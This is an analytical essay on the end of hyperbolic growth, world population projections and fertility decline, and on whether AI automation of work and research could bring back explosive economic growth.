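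In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, argues that von Foerster never believed the date. In Rocha's account, von Foerster's larger point was that complex systems regulate themselves, so past data cannot predict their future. Population did regulate itself, but the argument gives no date for this, so almost any outcome would have been consistent with it.

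### Two later fits to the population record

Physicists have continued to refit the curve. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, uses data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and finds strictly hyperbolic growth in only about three centuries of it. In his equation, the growth rate has a constant part and a part that rises with population, N:

growth rate = 1/T + N/C

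While population was small, the constant part dominated, so growth was nearly exponential, at 0.036% a year, until about 3000 BC. This corresponds to a T of 2,800 years. The paper's abstract gives 2,080, but that does not match its other constants. The second part grew with population and overtook the constant part around 1191. If nothing else had changed, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today, and the singularity would come in 3130.

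Around 1693, however, both constants change. With about 580 million people alive, the fitted growth rate jumps from 0.09% to 0.39% a year, and the new curve reaches a singularity in 2030. Growth accelerates both before and after the jump, so the fit supports neither a single smooth process nor a series of steady growth rates. The exact size of the jump depends on the HYDE database's rough figures for the years before 1800.

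Yakovenko attributes the jump to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. He finds that from 1700 to 2000 atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population, by 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. This correlation is weak evidence of a cause, because many things rose steeply along with population. In addition, coal supplied only a small share of the world's energy until well into the nineteenth century, which is too late to explain a jump in 1693.

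After 2000, population falls clearly below the hyperbola. Yakovenko therefore changes the formula so that the number under the fraction can never reach zero:

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Here t is the year, and C is 263 billion. The curve now peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of becoming infinite. It is symmetrical, so population then falls as quickly as it rose and by 2062 is back to 5.82 billion, the curve's value for 1998. Yakovenko's explanation is that growth could not keep accelerating once its timescale had shrunk to about the length of a human life.

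The current population is already above the predicted maximum, although the World Bank series that Yakovenko used runs slightly lower than the UN's. Growth rates are a better test because they hardly depend on which series is used. The formula implies growth of about 0.4% in 2026, less than half the UN figure. It also puts the fastest growth in 1998, at 1.6% a year, thirty years after the actual peak. For population to stop growing in 2030, the yearly surplus of births over deaths, now almost 70 million, would have to fall to zero within four years.

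Yakovenko writes that a delay of a decade or two would not alter the main findings. His web page, *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, last updated in February 2026, lists talks on the subject through August.

Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues fit much the same history but project a very different future. They plot one divided by the growth rate, which falls in a straight line to zero if growth is hyperbolic. Their line begins around 1680 and points to a singularity in 2026, but it turns upward in about 1966. For the period since then, they fit a population proportional to (t − 1919)^1.1, which has no peak, and the number of people added each year keeps rising slowly forever. This formula implies growth of 1.03% in 2026, which is too high, whereas Yakovenko's is too low.

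Both formulas fit total population closely over the past three centuries, but one predicts a steep decline from 2030 and the other predicts endless growth. Neither includes births, deaths or the ages of the people alive, which determine how population changes over the next few decades.

### World output since 1950

Output growth has slowed less than population growth. In the next table, the GWP figures are Roodman's, and the population figures come from Kremer's table up to 1990 and from the UN after that.

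| Period | GWP growth (% a year) | Population growth (% a year) | Growth in GWP per person (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 4.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 1960s | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 1970s | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980s | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1990s | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2000s | 3.8 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and rose by more than 6% in 2021. Output then grew by between 3% and 4% a year through 2025, so growth has averaged about 3% a year since 2019.

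GWP growth was 1.4 percentage points lower in the 2010s than in the 1960s. Slower population growth accounts for 0.8 points of that. Growth in output per person fell sharply in the 1970s and 1980s but later recovered most of the loss, largely because China, India and other poorer countries grew quickly.

Poorer countries can grow by adopting technology that exists elsewhere, so faster world growth does not necessarily mean that people are producing new ideas faster. Growth in the richest countries is a better guide to the pace of new ideas, since they have less to copy.

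### Steady growth in the United States

US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and by about 2% since the 1950s. Even the Great Depression had little lasting effect on the trend. Despite this steadiness, Charles Jones's accounting suggests that the economy has not settled at a natural rate of growth.

More than 80% of the growth since the 1950s came from sources that cannot last, mainly more schooling and a rising share of people in research. If these sources ran out and population kept growing by 1% a year, growth in income per person would eventually fall to about 0.3% a year. On this accounting, past growth was steady because several temporary increases happened to add up to a fairly constant rate.

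A slowdown in research also takes a long time to affect growth. If λ is 1 and β is 3, the slower growth of research employment in OECD countries since 2003 would eventually lower the growth rate of technology from about 1.4% to 0.9%. But half of that fall would take about 19 years, because slower growth in research also means that ideas are used up more slowly. Continued growth near the old rate is therefore only weak evidence against Jones's forecast.

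### Alexander's broken loop

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that growth stopped accelerating because extra output stopped producing extra people. After the demographic transition, richer societies bought more machines and education instead. Machines such as tractors can replace many farm workers but cannot invent better machines. Without the feedback from output to population, growth settled at a roughly constant rate.

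Alexander dates the change to about 1960, using a graph of how long the world economy took to double. The horizontal axis shows years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, so the span from 10 to 20 years takes up as much space as the span from 1,000 to 2,000. The points fall close to a straight line until about 1960, when doubling times stop shrinking. But this scale stretches out the most recent decades. If the axis counts back from 2100 instead, those decades bunch together, and the break is much harder to see.

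The break also appears when growth is compared with the size of the economy, a comparison that doesn't require choosing a date. World output has grown more than fivefold since 1970. With Roodman's B of 0.55, its growth rate should have risen to about two and a half times its earlier level. Instead, it fell from 4.9% a year in the 1960s to 3.5% in the 2010s.

But the timing is a problem for Alexander's explanation. Growth in output per person fell from 2.9% a year in the 1960s to 1.2% in the 1980s. Most people who began research careers in the 1980s were born in the 1950s and early 1960s, before population growth peaked, so a shortage of new inventors could not have caused that fall. Oil prices and the end of the postwar recovery had more to do with it. Alexander's argument better explains why growth has not accelerated since.

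Davidson also puts the break much earlier, around 1880 in rich countries. If so, the world total stopped accelerating in 1960, long after the loop had broken in the countries that produced most new technology.

The loop also did not break completely. Jones's accounting shows that as the United States grew richer, a growing share of its people worked as researchers. Higher output still led to more research, but by drawing on the existing population. This can partly replace population growth for a long time, though it has a limit.

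Straus reports in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms* that new research finds lower birth rates have not reduced GDP. This counts against Alexander's argument only if it holds for the whole world, because a country with few births can still use ideas from other countries. The finding suggests that ageing countries can keep growing for some time, which Jones's model also allows.

### How long a pause could last

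The slowdown could instead be a pause. Population growth slowed for centuries after AD 1, and again around the Black Death, before reaching new highs. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues also find long periods of steady growth between periods of acceleration, including one from 1100 to 1680. Their growth rates for ancient times are uncertain, though, because they combined and smoothed other people's estimates.

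The present slowdown is much shorter in years than these earlier ones. But the economy now grows far more in a decade than it once did in a millennium, so the number of doublings is a fairer comparison. World output rose by about 0.6 doublings between AD 1 and 1000, and by about 2.7 between 1970 and 2025. Measured in doublings, the present slowdown is already more than four times as long as the one between AD 1 and 1000.

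Growth since 1990 has repeatedly fallen short of Roodman's model, but we can use the model to estimate how much longer the slowdown could plausibly last. Suppose world output grows by 3% a year from 2019, the last year in his data. The model's trend growth rate starts at 7.1% and rises with output, so over 17 years actual growth would average about 5 percentage points a year below the trend. The model allows for random shocks of about 10 points in a typical year, but these partly cancel out over time, so their average over 17 years has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points.

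Ten more years of steady growth would therefore leave growth two standard deviations below the trend by 2036, which would be strong evidence against a chance pause even with the very large shocks in Roodman's model. With shocks of 2 points, closer to the modern economy's actual variation, the years from 2019 to 2025 already provide strong evidence against one.

A pause between Hanson's growth modes is much harder to rule out. His record implies a roughly 8% chance of a transition per doubling. At that rate, the chance of seeing no transition would fall to one half only after eight more doublings, which would take almost 200 years at 3% growth. Hardly any evidence from this century could count against such a theory unless a new mode arrived.

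If acceleration has ended for good, growth should stay near its present rate or decline. Jones's version predicts a decline as schooling and the research share level off, so several decades of 2% US growth without further increases in either would count against it. On Alexander's account, growth also stays steady or slows while output cannot produce more researchers, but acceleration can return if something other than population growth lets output do so again. Until that happens, his explanation and a permanent end to acceleration predict the same thing, so more years of steady growth cannot distinguish them.

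## When world population will peak and how far it may fall

Yakovenko's curve has population peaking in 2030, and the curve of Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues has no peak. Demographers can estimate the peak more precisely because they count people by age, and most of the women who will have children in the next thirty years are already alive. They expect the peak between the mid-2050s and the mid-2080s, at 9 to 10.3 billion people. Their estimates differ mainly because they disagree about how fast fertility will fall in Africa and whether it will recover where it is already very low.

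### How projections work

A projection starts with the number of people of each age and sex. To move the population forward a year, demographers multiply the number at each age by the share who survive, and make the survivors a year older. Women at each age have children at an assumed rate, and the babies form a new youngest group. Finally, demographers add immigrants and subtract emigrants. For women of age x in year t, this gives

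F(x+1, t+1) = F(x, t)·s(x, t) + M(x, t)

where F is the number of women, s is the share who survive the year, and M is net migration. The number of births is

births in year t = sum of F(x, t)·f(x, t) over ages 15 to 49

where f is births per woman at that age. Adding up f over all ages gives the total fertility rate. Do the Math's *Peak Population Projections*, a guide to building such a model, also lists the ratio of boys to girls at birth, which determines how many of the babies can later become mothers.

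The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, which covers 237 countries and areas, projects that life expectancy will rise only gradually, from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. Migration hardly changes the world total. Most of the disagreement about future world population is therefore about fertility.

### Why population keeps growing after fertility falls

A population with many young people grows for decades after fertility drops to replacement. Demographers call this population momentum.

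Suppose everyone in a country has their children at 30 and dies at 90, and each generation has been twice as large as the one before. The country has 4 million people under 30, 2 million aged 30 to 59, and 1 million aged 60 to 89. Fertility now drops to replacement. Over the next thirty years, the 4 million young people have 4 million children, and the population rises from 7 million to 4 + 4 + 2, or 10 million. Thirty years later it reaches 12 million and stops growing. The population has grown by 71% with fertility at replacement, because the generations that died were smaller than the ones born.

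The world is in a similar but milder position. The UN expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to rise from almost 2.0 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. It attributes 79% of population growth up to 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to today's young age structure. Even a sudden drop to replacement fertility would therefore not stop growth soon.

Momentum can also shrink a population. If the country in the example had 1 million young people, 2 million in the middle group and 4 million old people, its population would fall from 7 million to 3 million over sixty years, even with fertility at replacement. The UN identifies 18 countries and areas where an older age structure will be the main cause of decline up to 2054, and where population would probably keep falling even if fertility rose substantially.

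### The UN's projection

The UN's main projection is that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN estimates an 80% chance that population will peak this century, up from about 30% in its 2013 estimate.

The UN's projection for 2100 is now 700 million lower than it was in 2013. The UN attributes the earlier peak partly to unexpectedly low fertility in some of the largest countries, particularly China. Most of the change is recent. As Our World in Data notes, population was still growing in 2100 in the UN's 2019 projections, at 10.9 billion. The 2022 projections were the first to show a peak this century, at 10.4 billion in 2086.

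The UN usually updates its population projections every two years, but in October 2026 its Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as the latest. The current projection therefore leaves out more than two years of birth data.

The UN also simulates many possible futures to produce ranges for its projections. In its 2022 edition, the 95% range for 2100 was 8.9 billion to 12.4 billion people. Such a range should be wider if fertility tends to miss the projection in the same direction in many countries at once, because those errors would add up in the world total instead of mostly canceling out, as independent errors would.

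Countries will reach their population peaks at very different times. By 2024, population had already peaked in 63 countries and areas, with 28% of the world's people. The UN expects another 48 to peak by 2054. The combined population of the remaining 126, which include India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States, should grow by 38% over the same period. The UN expects nine of them, including Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to double their populations. The date of the world peak depends heavily on how quickly fertility falls in these 126.

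### Where IIASA and IHME differ

Two other research institutes make widely used world projections. IIASA, near Vienna, classifies people by education as well as age and sex. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) summarises its latest work, a study by Samir KC. IHME, a health research institute at the University of Washington, published a population forecast in 2020 and updated the fertility part in 2024.

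| Projection | Peak (billions) | Peak year | 2100 (billions) | Fertility late in the century or beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | 10.3 | mid-2080s | 10.2 | 1.8 |
| IIASA, central scenario | just over 10 | about 2080 | about 10 | 1.75 |
| IHME | 9.7 | 2064 | 8.8 | 1.6 |

The UN's figure of 1.8 comes from an earlier edition, described in Global Issues' *The Birthrate Blues* (2024), and IHME's figure of 1.6 from its 2024 update. IIASA's population figures for the peak and 2100 follow from the percentage declines it gives.

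Africa accounts for much of the difference. Fertility there is still almost 4 births per woman, and the UN expects it to drop below 3 by 2050 and approach 2 by the end of the century. In the edition of the UN projections that Global Issues describes, about 18 countries, mostly African and together holding 15% of the world's people, still have fertility above replacement in 2100. IHME's *Fertility forecasts and their implications for population growth* (2024) projects only six such countries. It also projects that more than half of all babies in 2100 will be born in sub-Saharan Africa, so a small change in the fertility assumed there has a large effect on the world total.

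IHME expects a faster fall partly because of how it models fertility. According to the Taipei Times (2024), it follows women born in the same year through their childbearing years and accounts for education and access to contraception. If both spread quickly, its projected fertility falls quickly. The UN relies more on how fast each country's fertility has fallen in the past and how fast fertility fell elsewhere. IIASA also accounts for education, but its central scenario has almost the same long-run fertility as the UN's, and so a similar population in 2100.

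Past demographic transitions give some support to a faster fall. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, compare changes in birth and death rates across countries. They find that later transitions were substantially faster than earlier ones, and that fertility began to fall at very different income levels, especially in the late twentieth century. African countries may therefore not need to become rich before their birth rates fall, though their transitions won't necessarily be as fast as those elsewhere.

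The other difference concerns countries already below replacement. The UN's model allows fertility in these countries to rise back towards a long-run average, which it estimates partly from countries where annual rates have risen after a low. IHME expects little such recovery. With fertility at 1.6 children per woman instead of 1.8, each generation has 11% fewer children.

### The case that the UN's peak is too late and too high

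Recent birth counts are often lower than the UN expected. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, argue that world fertility is probably now below replacement for the first time in history. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, which is 1.3 billion lower and about thirty years earlier than the UN projects.

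Part of their argument is that the usual replacement figure of 2.1 is too low for the world as a whole. The formula is

replacement fertility = (1 + boys born per girl) / (share of girls who survive to childbearing age)

In The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here*, Fernández-Villaverde calculates Britain's replacement fertility rate as 2.06/0.98, or 2.10 births per woman. Worldwide, about 1.08 boys are born per girl, and 94% of girls survive long enough to have children, so the replacement rate is 2.08/0.94, or 2.21. He estimates world fertility in 2024 at 2.18, compared with the UN's 2.25. His estimate is only 0.03 below replacement, which is too small a gap to show that world fertility has already fallen below that level, but even the UN's estimate is only slightly above it.

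Latin America provides some of the clearest evidence. The UN estimated 705,000 births in Colombia, but the national statistics agency counted 510,000, 28% fewer, according to the Washington Examiner's *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level*. Mexico's fertility fell from about seven children per woman in 1970 to around two in 2014 and 1.6 in 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, notes that Mexico City, Bogotá and Santiago now have lower fertility than Tokyo, and that China's fertility may already be lower than Japan's. China's statistics bureau counted 7.92 million births in 2025, down from 9.54 million the year before.

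Evidence from other countries is more mixed. India's official sample survey put fertility at 1.9 in 2023, close to the UN's estimate of just under 2. South Korea's fertility has recently risen, though only to about 0.8.

In 37 countries with recent data, there were about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. This implies that the UN had expected about 17.7 million births there, roughly 13% of the world total. If births everywhere else matched the projection, the world shortfall would be only 1.2%. An estimate of 2.18 instead of 2.25 requires a shortfall of about 3%, so it holds only if births elsewhere were also below the projection. Many births in Africa go unregistered, which makes the number there hard to check.

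A 3% shortfall in births also explains little of the gap between the two peaks, since it amounts to about 4 million births a year, or around 125 million people over thirty years. By the mid-2050s, the UN expects nearly 10 billion people, almost 1 billion more than Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick do. For births alone to close that gap, they would have to average between a fifth and a quarter below the UN's projection over the next thirty years. The 2056 peak therefore depends much more on fertility continuing to fall than on errors in today's figures.

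This assumption is not extreme, though. AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think* compares such forecasts with the UN's low-fertility scenario, which assumes about half a child fewer per woman than the main projection and in which population also peaks around 2055. The recent counts make this scenario more plausible, especially if fertility in Africa falls as fast as it did in Latin America. They do not make it the most likely outcome, because the countries with the best evidence of a shortfall account for a small share of the world's births.

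### Whether very low fertility recovers

A low annual birth rate can mean that women are having fewer children, or just that they are having them later. The total fertility rate is a snapshot of one year, which demographers call period fertility. Cohort fertility is the number of children that women born in a given year actually have over their lives. If women keep having the same number of children but at steadily later ages, then approximately

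period fertility = cohort fertility × (1 − r)

where r is the yearly rise in the average age at birth. Suppose every woman has two children, but this year's mothers are on average 0.1 years older than last year's. Period fertility is then 1.8. Once the average age stops rising, the rate returns to two, although nobody is having a larger family.

This effect was once a good reason to expect fertility to recover. In 2012, Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng argued in *New Cohort Fertility Forecasts for the Developed World* that low period fertility in rich countries mostly reflected later childbearing. They estimated that women born in 1975 in 37 developed countries would have 1.8 children on average, well above many annual fertility rates at the time. Period fertility did rise in much of Europe in the 2000s, but then fell again.

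Postponement cannot explain today's lowest fertility rates. Even if the average age at childbirth in South Korea were rising by 0.15 years every year, which would be fast, a period rate of 0.8 would correspond to only 0.94 children per woman. Even a rate of 1.8 is below replacement, so an end to postponement would slow population decline in most rich countries but not prevent it.

Cohort fertility is also the better test of whether countries recover from low fertility. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) find that cohort fertility has not rebounded where it has fallen to a low level. They conclude that persistently low fertility is likely over a long horizon, though still uncertain. Cohort fertility can be measured only after women have finished having children, so this evidence covers few generations and provides little information about women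 now in their twenties.

Fertility is also lower because women who have children are having fewer of them. Geruso and Spears calculate that childlessness explains only 38% of the decline in cohort fertility in the advanced economies they studied, and just 6% of the difference between India's high-fertility districts and those below replacement. In many places, mothers have too few children on average to replace the population, so helping more people become parents would not be enough unless families also became larger.

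Governments have had little success in raising cohort fertility, the number of children women have over their lifetimes. A cash bonus may persuade couples to have a planned child a year sooner, which raises the birth rate now and lowers it later. South Korea's fertility rose for the first time in nine years, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025), and rose again the next year. It is too early to know whether South Korean women will have more children in total. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year, but its fertility fell from 1.24 to 0.87 children per woman over the past decade.

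Fernández-Villaverde told AEI that the fertility rebound the UN assumes "does not make a lot of sense". Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick test whether one worldwide cause could explain the fall in fertility. They separate fertility in 236 countries and areas since 1950 into a shared component and a trend specific to each country. The shared component peaked in 1978. Today's decline comes from the country trends, 219 of which are negative, with none levelling off. The steepest falls are in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women.

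They find that none of the usual explanations fits this pattern and suggest, in what they call a conjecture, that modern life itself makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) suggests that birth control may explain the 1978 peak, with a delay, because it was harder to obtain than simple accounts imply. Either cause could keep fertility low, but we can't predict from either the precise level at which it would settle.

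Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also argue that small changes in each family's behaviour can produce a large fall in fertility, from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman, because people have whole numbers of children. In a group of ten women, that means 13 children instead of 18, so five of them have one child fewer. Fertility could recover fairly quickly in the same way if preferences changed.

Their stronger point is that no economic force pushes fertility back to replacement. If fewer children made housing or education cheap enough, parents might respond by having more, but there is no reason fertility would settle at exactly 2.1 children per woman. They expect a small rebound as the trend toward later births slows. East Asia would stay near 1 and Latin America around 1.2, while northern Europe might hold near 1.5.

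The UN also thinks a return to replacement fertility is very unlikely in the 24 countries with fertility below 1.4 and a population already past its peak, putting the chance within thirty years at 0.1%. The disagreement is mostly about partial recoveries, such as from 1.0 to 1.3 births per woman. In *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*, Marois and Lutz (2026) also think low fertility may last, but they are more optimistic about its effects. The evidence supports a small rise in annual fertility rates in some countries, but gives little reason to expect a return to replacement.

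### Population after 2100

When fertility stays constant, the size of each generation relative to the last is roughly fertility divided by replacement fertility. At 1.5 children per woman, this is 1.5/2.1, or 0.71, so each generation is almost 30% smaller than its parents'. If a generation lasts 30 years, the time for the population to halve is

30 × ln 2 / ln(2.1/1.5) = 62 years

The next table gives the results for other rates. The last column assumes a population of 10 billion that has already adjusted to the given fertility rate.

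| Fertility | Change per generation | Years to halve | Population after 200 years (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | none | never | 10 |
| 2.0 | −5% | 426 | 7.2 |
| 1.75 | −17% | 114 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | −29% | 62 | 1.1 |
| 1.2 | −43% | 37 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | −52% | 28 | 0.07 |

The slow decline the UN projects between the 2080s and 2100 is a poor guide to what follows, because large generations from the era of growth are still alive at the peak, and population falls faster once they have died. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, argue that the fertility rates already normal in much of the world would bring a faster and deeper decline than most people realize. They worry that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to extinction.

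KC's study, from November 2026, extends detailed projections to 2300. In IIASA's central scenario, population falls by only 2.4% between the peak and 2100, but by another 58% over the following two centuries, to about 4.2 billion. This is more than the 3.0 billion in the table for the same fertility of 1.75, partly because 23 countries with 28% of the world's people reach their peak only after 2100. Longer lives also add to the total.

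The scenarios are versions of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a set of stories about future development that climate researchers use. KC leaves out one of the five, which describes lasting inequality, because he assumes that all countries and education groups gradually converge on the same fertility and life expectancy. In the other four, the population in 2300 ranges from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. The largest is 16 times the smallest, compared with 1.6 times in 2100.

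This enormous range comes from modest differences in fertility. If one population's fertility is about 40% higher than another's, such as 2.1 children per woman instead of 1.5, the ratio between their sizes grows tenfold in 200 years. Both rates are well within recent experience. The projections to 2300 are therefore best read as calculations of what various fertility rates would lead to, since no one has a good way to predict which rate people will choose in the 2200s.

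### Whether high-fertility groups will take over

Average fertility could rise even if no group changed its behaviour, because groups with large families become a larger share of the population. The Amish in North America and ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel are common examples. Jones counts this among the possible ways to avoid the stagnation in his model.

Suppose 10 million people in a world of 10 billion have four children per woman, while everyone else has 1.5. The small group nearly doubles every generation, while the rest shrinks by 29%. World population falls to about 1.8 billion after 180 years and then begins to grow. The high-fertility group becomes the majority after about 210 years. Even if such groups eventually restore growth, world population could still fall a long way first.

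The result also requires most children to stay in the group and have large families. If a quarter of them leave in each generation and adopt everyone else's habits, the group takes about 350 years to become the majority. If almost half leave, the group stops growing, because each woman has only about 2.1 children who stay.

There is good theoretical reason to expect some effect of this kind, because parents pass on both genes and culture, but recent history points the other way. Geruso and Spears, quoted on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026), write that fertility is low or falling among both secular and religious populations, and that birth rates have been falling for centuries. Two hundred years ago almost every population had large families, and nearly all of them later shifted to smaller ones. A group would have to resist that shift for about another two hundred years to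 take over in the example.

The groups with the highest fertility have also seen some of the largest falls. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only very religious societies to sustain a fertility rate of 1.8, which is still below replacement, but they accept that a change in the population's make-up could prove their forecast wrong. A few exceptional groups might keep their high fertility for centuries. This possibility makes population after 2200 more uncertain, but it has little bearing on the peak or the first century of decline.

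### Stabilisation or decline

The evidence favours a decline in world population, rather than stabilisation, for at least several generations after the peak. People often picture the demographic transition as ending with a stable population, in which low birth rates match low death rates. That would need fertility to average about 2.1 children per woman for generations, and no known mechanism keeps it there. Two-thirds of people already live in countries where fertility is below two children per woman, and the UN, IIASA and IHME all expect world fertility to be below replacement by 2100. This matters for Jones's model, in which income per person has a ceiling only if the population shrinks.

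Population could still stabilise at a lower level if fertility eventually recovers. Spears, Vyas and colleagues include such recoveries in their projections past 2100, and find that the eventual size of the population depends on when the recovery begins. Suppose population is 10 billion and fertility has settled at 1.5. If fertility returns to replacement after 60 years, the population will have fallen to about 5 billion by then. If the return takes 120 years, the population will have fallen to 2.6 billion, and if it takes 180 years, to 1.3 billion. Momentum would then reduce each of these totals further, because the young generations would be smaller than the old ones. To get back to 10 billion, women would have to average more than 2.1 children for several generations.

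## Whether AI can take the place of a growing population

Jones's ceiling on income per person applies only if a shrinking population remains the source of new ideas. AI is the leading alternative source. If machines can do research and other work, higher output can buy more machines, which then raise output further, just as higher output once supported more people. This feedback loop would not need population growth. Whether it would lead to explosive growth depends mainly on how much of the work machines can take over, and how quickly.

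### Growth when machines do all the work

Imagine an economy in which machines, including computers that run AI, do every job. Output is

Y = A·K

where K is capital, meaning all the machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. Twice the machines make twice the output, because no shortage of workers holds them back. If people invest a share i of output, and a share w of the capital wears out each year, then

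growth rate of capital = i·A − w

Suppose people invest 25% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and A, the annual output per unit of capital, is one-third. Capital and output then grow by 3.3% a year. If A doubles, they grow by 11.7% a year, and if it quadruples, by 28%.

Better technology has a much weaker effect today than in the automated economy because workers are scarce. If output varies with capital to the power 0.3 and the workforce is fixed, a single doubling of A eventually raises output 2.7-fold, and then growth stops. In the automated economy, the same doubling permanently raises the growth rate, so steady technical progress makes growth accelerate.

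In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI also account for the effect of research. They use Bloom and colleagues' US data, which imply that 1% more research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 0.32%. Suppose output rises by 1%, and people reinvest it so that research and every other input they can buy also rise by 1%. Better technology then adds 0.32% to output, and the other inputs add d%, where d depends on how many of the necessary inputs money can buy. If the two add up to more than 1%, each round of reinvestment raises output by a larger percentage than the last.

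| Economy | Inputs that output can buy, besides ideas | d | d + 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, land's share one-third | People and tools | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Farming, land's share one-fifth | People and tools | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Industry with human workers | Machines | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Full automation | Machines that do all the work | 1.00 | 1.32 |

The figure for industry is generous because it rests on the assumption that research effort can keep rising with output while population stays constant. Full automation exceeds the threshold by a wide margin. Growth would accelerate even if shortages of land or materials meant that doubling all the machines raised output by only a little more than 60%.

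Erdil and Besiroglu also have an argument that needs no new ideas at all. If digital workers are cheap enough, their numbers alone could make output grow by more than 30% a year. In their model, the share of output that people would have to invest is

share = (price of a digital worker / $150,000)^0.7

They estimate that computing equal to one human brain costs about $15,000, which means people would have to invest 20% of output, a fairly ordinary share. But matching the brain may take ten times as much computing as they assume, which would raise the price to $150,000 and require people to invest everything they produced. The $15,000 also leaves out the cost of a body. If each digital worker needed its own $100,000 industrial robot, the necessary share would be 83%. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so the necessary share falls with time, especially for work that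 needs no robot.

### Davidson's forecast of 2021

Davidson published his report in June 2021, when Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether economics could rule out AI that transforms the economy this century. He gave three reasons to think it could not. First, AI systems could restore the loop by taking the place of extra people. Second, most models built to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century also predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour. Third, growth has risen greatly before, and if we do not understand why, 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another rise.

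His probabilities for growth in GWP per person over the rest of the century were:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | 30% |
| Above 5% for more than twenty years, but never explosive | 8% |
| Between 1.5% and 5% | 25% |
| Below 1.5% | 40% |

The probabilities add up to 103% because of rounding. Davidson warned that on another day he might have put the probability of explosive growth anywhere from 15% to 60%.

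The 30% comes mostly from two estimates. He gave a 45% chance that by 2080 someone would build a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do anything a top-quality person could do working remotely. If that happened, he put the chance of explosive growth at 60%, based on an 80% chance that such AI tends to produce explosive growth and a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck prevents it. Multiplying 45% by 60% gives 27%, and a small chance of explosive growth without AI brings the total close to 30%. His estimate conditional on advanced AI is 60%, not 30% as Erdil and Besiroglu describe it.

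Economists were far more sceptical. In a 2018 survey, every expert was at least 90% confident that growth per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. Davidson replied that the experts were shown growth data only from 1900 onwards and that the survey did not mention AI. The experts also rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. These limitations weaken the survey as evidence about AI, but the economists might have given the same forecasts anyway.

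Some critics said that growth of 30% a year is too far outside experience, since even China averaged only about 9.5% between 1979 and 2018. Davidson replied that 3% growth would have looked just as impossible to anyone who had seen only the centuries before 1900. He gave more weight to the objection that no particular industry shows signs of explosive growth, which he thought made explosive growth overall unlikely within about twenty years.

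### The innovation network

Davidson's report treated research as a single activity, but *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides it into sectors and lets progress in one speed up research in the others. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better tools in one sector make research elsewhere more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* expresses this condition as a requirement that each dollar spent on running AI models eventually return more than a dollar of output.

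An example with invented numbers shows why the connections matter. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.5%. Each round is half the size of the last, so the total gain levels off at 2%. Now suppose that 1% better software also leads to 0.6% better chips, and that 1% better chips lead to 0.9% better software. The route through chips adds 0.54%, so the original 1% leads to a further 1.04%. Each round is now larger than the one before, although neither route could sustain growth alone.

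Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors, it reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

Full automation of software research is a demanding requirement, even if the 5% makes it look modest, because it includes choosing which experiments to run and judging the results. It is also uncertain how much hardware matters. In March 2025, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gave about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for the loop through better chip technology, and 80% for the loop through making more chips. The two loops with the higher estimates depend on factories, which take longer to build than software.

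### Tasks that stay hard to automate

Suppose a laboratory needs an hour of design and an hour of testing to discover each new material, so 100 hours of work produce 50 discoveries. If AI does the design instantly and for free, the staff can spend all 100 hours on testing and make 100 discoveries. This doubles the laboratory's output, but further improvements in design cannot raise it again.

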